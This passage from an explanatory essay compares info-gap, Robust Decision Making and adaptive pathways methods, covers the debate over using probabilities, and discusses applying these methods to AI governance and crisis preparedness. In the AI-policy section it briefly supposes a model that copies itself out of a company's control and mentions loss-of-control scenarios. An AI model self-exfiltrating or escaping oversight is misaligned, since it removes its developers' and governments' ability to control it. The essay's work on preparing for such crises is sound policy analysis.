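Ben-Haim rejects the comparison with Wald. His reply is that info-gap doesn't require anyone to know the worst case. A planner using Wald's rule has to set limits on $u$ before finding the worst result within them. In info-gap the range has no fixed limit, and the planner specifies a required result instead. Sniedovich answers that the size of the range can itself be part of the maximisation. To see how, give each pair of $h$ and $u$ a score of $h$ if the option meets the requirement, and 0 if it doesn't:

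$$\hat h(d) = \max_{h} \min_{u \in U(h)} \phi(h,u), \qquad \phi(h,u) = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } r(d,u) \ge r_c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This has the form of Wald's rule, so Sniedovich is right about the mathematics. Whether info-gap deserves to be called a new theory doesn't matter much to someone choosing a flood defence, though. Ben-Haim is right that planners need different information to use the two rules, and that the rules can lead to different choices. If the planner knows only that $u$ is at least 0, applying Wald's rule directly to the payoffs leads to Q, which has a payoff of at least 40, while info-gap leads to P when a payoff of 70 is required.

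The objection about locality matters more, and Ben-Haim's reply about the worst case does not answer it, because a range with no fixed limit still grows outward from the estimate and the test still stops at the first failure. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, describes two attempts by Jim Hall, who had used info-gap on flood risk, to fix this. Hall and Harvey (2009) assumed that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. Hine and Hall (2010) assumed only that the true value is to some extent clustered around it. Either assumption would justify starting from the estimate, but each also requires a judgement about likelihood, which info-gap was supposed to do without.

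This seems a reasonable trade-off in many cases. Planners often have an estimate that is better than a guess but not good enough to support a probability distribution, and info-gap suits them well. Locality is also harmless when only one input matters and more of it is always better, as with P and Q. If 60 is required, P fails when $u$ is below 6 and Q when it is below 5, so Q succeeds wherever P does, and testing the whole range would give the same ranking as info-gap. Locality becomes a problem when there are thresholds or several interacting inputs. In those cases, or when the estimate is a guess, an analyst should at least repeat the calculation from several estimates and check the options across the full range.

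### Direct comparisons

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied info-gap and RDM to the same problem. The team included Lempert, who developed RDM, and a user of info-gap. They compared paths for greenhouse gas emissions when high concentrations might trigger abrupt climate change. They used a modified version of DICE, an economic model of climate change, in which carbon dioxide above an uncertain threshold causes a costly collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation. According to Sniedovich, who reviewed a 2011 draft, they tested four strategies in 2,662 futures that varied four inputs.

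The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues say the methods differ in the order of their analysis, in how they treat gains and losses, and in how they handle imprecise information about probabilities.

P and Q show how the treatment of gains can matter. Suppose again that $u$ could be anywhere from 0 to 20 and that the required result is 60. Info-gap favours Q. An RDM analyst who counts the futures in which each option meets the requirement also favours Q, which meets it over 75% of the range, compared with 70% for P. But an RDM analyst who looks at regret will favour P. Its largest regret is 40, when $u$ is 0, whereas Q's is 80, when $u$ is 20 and P would have yielded 200. Info-gap's robustness measure does not count this missed gain because Q has already met the requirement. The disagreement here comes from whether options are judged by a required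 result or by regret, not from whether the test is local.

Sniedovich argues that with only four strategies and 2,662 futures in the draft, the team could have checked every strategy in every future and had no need for a local test. He also could not check the results, because the draft did not give the payoffs. Both complaints are fair, although the published paper may differ from the draft. He also objected to the draft's statement that neither method strictly ranks the options, since Ben-Haim's books tell readers to choose the most robust one. Ben-Haim does say that, but he also writes that seeing the robustness of different options may lead people to change their earlier preferences. This is close to how Lempert wants people to use RDM.

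Matrosov and colleagues compared the same two methods in water planning in 2013. Much as with the climate study, Kwakkel and Haasnoot report that the methods reached fairly similar but not identical results in quite different ways. In another 2013 paper, Matrosov and colleagues compared RDM with a method that searches for the economic optimum, and there the results did differ. Roach and colleagues found substantial differences between the plans produced by info-gap and by robust optimisation. It is hard to say how much of this was due to locality. Info-gap tests a list of plans drawn up beforehand, while robust optimisation uses an algorithm to search for new ones, so the two could differ even if they measured robustness in the same way.

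The agreement between RDM and info-gap is somewhat reassuring for anyone choosing between them, but it doesn't show that the recommendations were good. When two methods use the same model and the same list of strategies, any mistakes in the model or the list can affect both results.

Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, applied both methods to a hypothetical case based on a stretch of river in the Rhine delta. They compared the tools each method needed, what the analysts learned and the resulting plans. They concluded that the methods complement each other because RDM shows the conditions in which a plan performs poorly and clarifies the trade-offs, while DAPP offers a way to deal with those conditions over time. They also found that RDM leaves the analyst to make many choices without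 direct guidance, and that earlier choices affect later results. This supports Lempert's worry that the answer may depend on the initial framing. All three researchers had helped to develop DAPP, so their finding that pathways are useful is unsurprising.

### Methods as sets of parts

In their chapter of the 2019 book, Kwakkel and Haasnoot suggest that analysts stop arguing about whole methods. They divide each method into five parts and ask which choice it makes for each:

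| Part | RDM | DAPP | Info-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the plan | Not specified, but often a main plan with contingency actions | A sequence of actions | Not considered |
| Where the futures come from | Sampling | Not specified, but they should show change over time | Sampling outward from a reference future |
| Where the strategies come from | An existing list, improved in rounds | Usually an existing list | An existing list |
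| Measure of robustness | Share of futures that meet a threshold, then regret | Usually a required result | Distance from the reference future to the first failure |
| How analysts study failure | Scenario discovery | Tipping points | Not considered |

Analysts can then replace one part with another. In many-objective RDM, for example, an algorithm searches for promising strategies before the stress test. Kwakkel and Haasnoot recommend such a search for a new reservoir, where engineers have many possible designs. The search would be less useful for an agency that already has a short list of options.

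The table also shows what each method lacks. DAPP arranges actions into pathways, but somebody has to find the actions first. Info-gap shows how far the future can differ from the estimate before an option fails, but it doesn't describe the full set of conditions in which the option fails. RDM describes those conditions through scenario discovery.

Kwakkel and Haasnoot describe a tipping point as essentially scenario discovery with a single input. The Inland Empire plan, however, failed only when three conditions held together. If the agency had relied on a tipping point for rainfall alone, it would have acted in many futures where its plan was still working. An agency in this position could first use scenario discovery to find the combination, then choose signposts for all three conditions and set the triggers on a pathways map.

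Analysts who combine parts in this way still have to choose a measure of robustness. In the example with P and Q, an analyst could keep the same options, model and futures and still reverse the recommendation by judging the options by regret instead of by whether they achieve a required result. Kwakkel and Haasnoot want analysts to state their choice for each part, which would at least let the people affected see where the recommendation came from.

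## The dispute over probabilities, and the use of these methods on AI

An official deciding how much to spend on a sea wall will want to know how likely a fast rise in sea level is. If glaciologists decline to say, the official still needs an answer and may take it from a lobbyist, a newspaper or a hunch. This is a good practical reason to ask experts for probabilities even when they are very unsure. People can also check the experts' numbers against events later and learn whose to trust. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle all the probabilities, but tells policymakers to maximise expected value anyway, using their best guesses. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes his advice to "do your best with probabilities and values".

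### Hidden weights

Leaving probabilities out is also harder than it looks. An analyst comparing the low and high sea walls from the first example might count the futures in which each wall's regret is 20 or less. The low wall meets this limit only when the sea rises slowly, and the high wall only when it rises fast. If "fast" means more than 0.6 cm a year and the analyst samples rates evenly from 0 to 1 cm a year, the low wall meets the limit in 60% of the futures. If the analyst samples evenly from 0 to 1.5 cm instead, the high wall meets it in 60% of them. Changing the sampling range therefore changes the recommendation, even with no new evidence about the sea.

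The count behaves like an expected utility. For $n$ futures and a regret threshold $\tau$,

$$\frac{\#\{f : r(s,f) \le \tau\}}{n} = \sum_f \frac{1}{n}\,v(s,f), \qquad v(s,f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(s,f) \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so every future in the sample gets a probability of $1/n$. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, three operations researchers, pointed out the same equivalence for their own measure of robustness in 1972.

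Hand-written scenarios have this problem too. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that US emergency planners used a set of 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. The resulting list of capabilities was skewed towards terrorism, although nobody had to claim that terrorism made up 80% of the risk.

The objection is weaker against scenario discovery. With either range of rates, the analyst would find that the low wall does badly when the sea rises by more than 0.6 cm a year. The town could then discuss how likely that is, and the number of futures above or below that rate wouldn't matter much.

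### Lempert's reply

Lempert accepts the use of probabilities, but in RDM they usually come in after the stress test, as when Robalino and Lempert worked out the odds that would justify adding a subsidy to a carbon tax. In their 2003 book, Lempert, Popper and Bankes also suggested testing strategies against a set of probability distributions, just as they are tested against a set of futures.

The town could do this with the engineer's 0.2 and the resident's 0.6 for $p$, the chance of a fast rise. Suppose a low wall on stronger foundations would score 90 if the sea rose slowly and 55 if it rose fast. Its expected utility is $90 - 35p$, which makes it the best of the three walls for any $p$ between about 0.22 and 0.8. Accepting it would lose the engineer one point (83 instead of the low wall's 84) and gain the resident five (69 instead of the high wall's 64).

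This approach responds to the worry that the best strategy under one set of guesses could be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. *Is it Ethical to Use a Single Probability Density Function?* (Lempert, Groves and Fischbach, 2013) connects RDM with the framework for ethical deliberation in Amartya Sen's *The Idea of Justice*. Its two examples are abrupt climate change and the management of the Colorado River.

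Requiring a probability for every risk can also lead planners to leave some risks out. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or below a minimum likelihood. They also point out that pandemic influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet its preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The ranking therefore did little to prepare the country for COVID-19, although it was roughly right about the type of disaster.

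Analysts can use probabilities without committing to a single best guess. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, attaches a range of probabilities to each term on its likelihood scale and separately states its confidence. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian method that measures how well each scenario agrees with a reference forecast and combines the scenarios to match it. This could suit a central bank that trusts its forecasting model, but under deep uncertainty the parties have no reference forecast that they all accept. Lempert's sets of distributions don't require one, but someone still has to decide where a set ends, as a town does when it considers probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves out 0.9.

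### Is robust satisficing a sound rule?

Satisficing means seeking a result that is good enough instead of the best one. Robust satisficing means preferring the strategy that is good enough across the widest range of possibilities. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, examined whether this is a sound rule for long-term policy. Lempert and his colleagues have written that RDM does not determine the best strategy, but Lempert has also called robustness and satisficing "particularly appropriate" for deep uncertainty, a claim the two philosophers take seriously.

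They doubt that a track record could support the rule, because the effects of long-term policies take decades to appear. Evidence that traditional methods fail would not help much either, since it would support any alternative as much as RDM. They conclude that the rule's appeal must depend mainly on whether it seems reasonable in itself.

To test this, they imagine a committee in which each member holds one of the probability distributions that the evidence allows. Several existing rules give one or two members all the power. One permits any strategy that at least one member thinks best, while another ranks strategies only by the lowest expected utility any member assigns them. Counting how many members find a strategy acceptable seems more sensible.

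The trouble is that "how many" requires a way of weighing the members. If the weights $w_i$ are the chances that each member's probability $p_i$ is the right one, they combine into a single probability, as the statistician Leonard Savage argued:

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The equally weighted average of the engineer's 0.2 and the resident's 0.6 is 0.4. Of the original two walls, the low one then scores higher, 68 to 66, and the town is again maximising expected utility.

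One reply, from Mogensen and Thorstad, is that if the evidence is too poor to support any single distribution, then no member of the committee is right, so the weights are not chances of being right. They are unsure how convincing this is, partly because DMDU researchers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also doesn't work for the usual RDM analysis, which counts futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen. The critics of RDM therefore seem to be right that a count of futures contains implicit probabilities. Analysts can avoid these probabilities by looking only at the worst case or the largest regret, but then a single extreme future may determine the result.

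The two philosophers also ask why a strategy should get credit for being good enough and not only for being the best, and they answer with a comparison to voting. Suppose 60% of the committee prefers a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefers a tax alone. If each member votes for one favourite, the combination wins. But if the committee can choose between two versions of the combination, one with a larger subsidy and one with a smaller, its supporters may split 30–30 and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, members can vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one version would also vote for the other.

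This only works if a member's standard for approval doesn't depend on which options are available. Because regret depends on the other strategies on the list, Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed threshold instead, such as a minimum level of income per head. Lempert, Popper and Bankes had defended regret on the grounds that decision makers don't want to look foolish later when their choice is compared with what they could have done. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding the voting problem matters much more.

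They also argue that if a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. That is a strong reason to use a fixed threshold for the worst risks. But if every available plan falls below the threshold in some future, the rule counts them all as equal failures there, even if one would save many more lives than the rest. It would be safer to report regret as well.

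Mogensen and Thorstad leave the question open. Approval voting may be better than voting for one favourite, but other voting methods might be better still, and some don't need a threshold for what is good enough. They call this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing in long-term policy.

### Scenarios against forecasts in an experiment

RDM is supposed to help people choose. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. All participants used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large set of options. The tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios to some participants and as forecasts to others.

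Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios chose strategies that did well over the full range of uncertainty significantly more often than people who saw forecasts. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to the scenario group focusing more on the worst futures.

This is useful evidence that presentation affects decisions, but it doesn't show that scenarios improve them unless one already believes that people should choose robust strategies. A supporter of probabilities could say that the scenarios made people worry too much about unlikely disasters. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both groups a problem with known probabilities and seeing which group gets better results on average.

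Phadnis and co-authors (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all with students as subjects. Two of them tested its effect on confidence, with opposite results.

### Lempert's work on AI

Lempert has written about AI since at least 2019, mostly to explore what kind of future it could bring. In *Bezos World or Levelers* (2019), he complained that much of the policy debate was about how to manage the problems that would arise if current trends continued. He wanted people to consider fundamentally different worlds, including one that would depend on algorithms with different goals from the usual ones.

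Later that year, in *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019) suggested putting RDM inside AI systems. They observed that virtually all automated decision systems maximise a single score. A system built on RDM would look for decisions that were acceptable under many assumptions about the world and several views of what matters. They hoped this would make automated decisions more inclusive, but called the idea "hopeful speculation" and wrote that nobody had yet used RDM in AI or machine learning.

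Lempert's most detailed work on AI policy is a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 participants, including business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, worked backwards from two desirable futures set in 2045. In Rising Choir, AI supports direct democracy and a global economy twenty times larger. In The Singularis, people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people without them. The organisers set existential risk aside.

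Each group took one future and imagined having written a best-seller in 2045 about how the world got there. A journalist then interviewed them about their "book". Over lunch they heard about the effects of earlier technologies on jobs, investment and monopolies, and in the afternoon they revised their stories. They had mostly challenged the scenarios' assumptions in the morning, but now they talked more broadly about institutions and regulation, including the government's shortage of AI expertise.

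This method is backcasting, or reasoning back from a desired future. It is not RDM, because nobody stress-tested a policy and things had gone well in both futures. The organisers thought the history had broadened the discussion, but they had no comparison group, and the participants might have moved on to larger questions in the afternoon without it. Lempert and colleagues recommend that future workshops formally test whether history helps, include a wider range of people, and have participants write their own scenarios.

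In his 2025 paper on the "Great Acceleration", the surge in human activity over the past 75 years, Lempert argues more generally that some transformation of society is now inevitable and that experts are sure to be surprised by it. He therefore wants them to use several models and develop robust policies together with the public. *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (Lempert, 2025) makes a similar argument for general readers. It mentions disruptive new technologies but is mainly about climate change.

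### Proposals and a pilot

Nobody appears to have published a completed RDM or DAPP study of AI policy as of early December 2026. There are proposals, a small pilot study and many crisis exercises.

Max Reddel's 2023 post *Rebooting AI Governance* is an early example of a proposal to use these methods on AI. Reddel proposed an agent-based model of governments, companies, civil society groups and users, and an algorithm to search for policies that do well in tens of thousands of futures. Reddel also outlined one model for fairness in AI and another for existential risk, but called them very rough and preliminary. A reader asked how the idea compared with MTAIR, a project that planned to combine experts' probabilities in a model of AI risk. The dispute over probabilities therefore already extended to AI, although neither side had a finished model to compare.

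In 2026 the proposals became more specific. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends RDM-style stress tests because AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already require stronger safeguards when a model becomes capable enough, but these triggers are internal and deal with each hazard separately. They would not clearly cover, for example, a model that copied itself out of a company's control but then failed to improve itself.

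Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each one. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. It could also require companies to post bonds, which they would lose if they didn't act when a trigger was met.

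The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues comes closest to an RDM study. They collected 28 scenarios about loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then rated how useful government capabilities would be in each scenario. They had listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice.

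They ranked the capabilities under five rules, much as an RDM analyst might compare several measures of robustness. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these rules. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government missing any one of them might fail.

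These results are only illustrative, as Mengesha and colleagues say. They also admit that when scenarios have no explicit weights, the choice of scenarios acts as an implicit weighting. Their choice leaned towards severe crises, because when several scenarios had the same combination of features, they kept the most severe one.

Other people test AI policies against one scenario at a time. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* tests a law making AI developers strictly liable for harm against a scenario where a company must choose between shutting down a dangerous model and keeping its lead over a Chinese rival. The law seems to make little difference there, although a supporter could reply that the scenario is implausible. An RDM analyst would ask how many other futures the law also fails in, and what those futures have in common.

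RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior US officials in a crisis involving artificial general intelligence. RAND says it also intends each scenario to serve as a signpost. Rich Girven reported that the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. The sessions could show where officials hesitate and which plans they lack. They can't replace a model, because having people play through thousands of futures would take too long and be too expensive.

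### What could serve as the model?

AI policy has no equivalent of the physical models used in water planning. Analysts would need to model how investment, research, company behaviour and regulation affect one another, and experts disagree about most of those links. Analysts could try several models, but all of them might leave out the same mechanism, as most of the Channel Tunnel forecasts did.

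In the pilot, the researchers used their own ratings instead of a model. This was quick, but a rating can't reveal an interaction that the rater didn't think of. RDM would probably work better, at least at first, on narrower questions such as electricity supply for data centres or support for displaced workers. Analysts already have usable models for these, and the main uncertainty is how fast AI will spread.

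Someone still has to choose the ranges. Robalino and Lempert ruled out futures in which an energy technology spread faster than any had before. A similar limit on AI could easily exclude what happens. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

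This supports Lempert's warning about relying on a single forecast, since a plan based on the superforecasters' best guess would have been too slow. It also shows that leaving out probabilities isn't enough, because an analyst who took the range of futures from superforecasters and AI experts could still have missed the actual outcome. Including the company leaders' forecasts would have helped, and this is easy in RDM because nobody has to agree that a future is likely before testing it.

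The same record also gives some support to those who favor probabilities. Todd could score the forecasts because people had made specific predictions, and most of the errors were in the same direction, so forecasters can try to correct them. Short-range forecasts have sometimes been good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks it covered, although they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. But benchmark scores and company revenues are fairly easy to forecast and check, so success with them is little evidence that anyone can give a good probability that a government will lose control of an AI system.

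### Can signposts keep pace?

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments should not rely on a single forecast of AI progress through 2030 and recommends controls that change as new evidence comes in. How well this works depends on how quickly governments can act. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to introduce and must be in place before AI systems score 80% on some test. If scores rise by 5 points a month, the trigger from the sea wall example becomes $80 - 5 \times 12 = 20$, so work should start when scores reach 20%. If they rise by 8 points a month, the trigger is $80 - 8 \times 12 = -16$, so a government that waited until systems scored above zero would be too late.

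AI companies can also keep new models private, so outsiders may see the signpost late. Mengesha and colleagues write that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a company has crossed one. They add that Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals, so crossing a threshold there may not lead to a pause. Monitoring is also expensive, and Mengesha warns that without steady funding, live indicators turn into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

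Governments could shorten the delay by passing laws in advance that take effect when a trigger is met. They could also take steps now that need few resources and would help in most futures. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and checking whether it already has working relationships with the AI companies and foreign regulators it would need to call.
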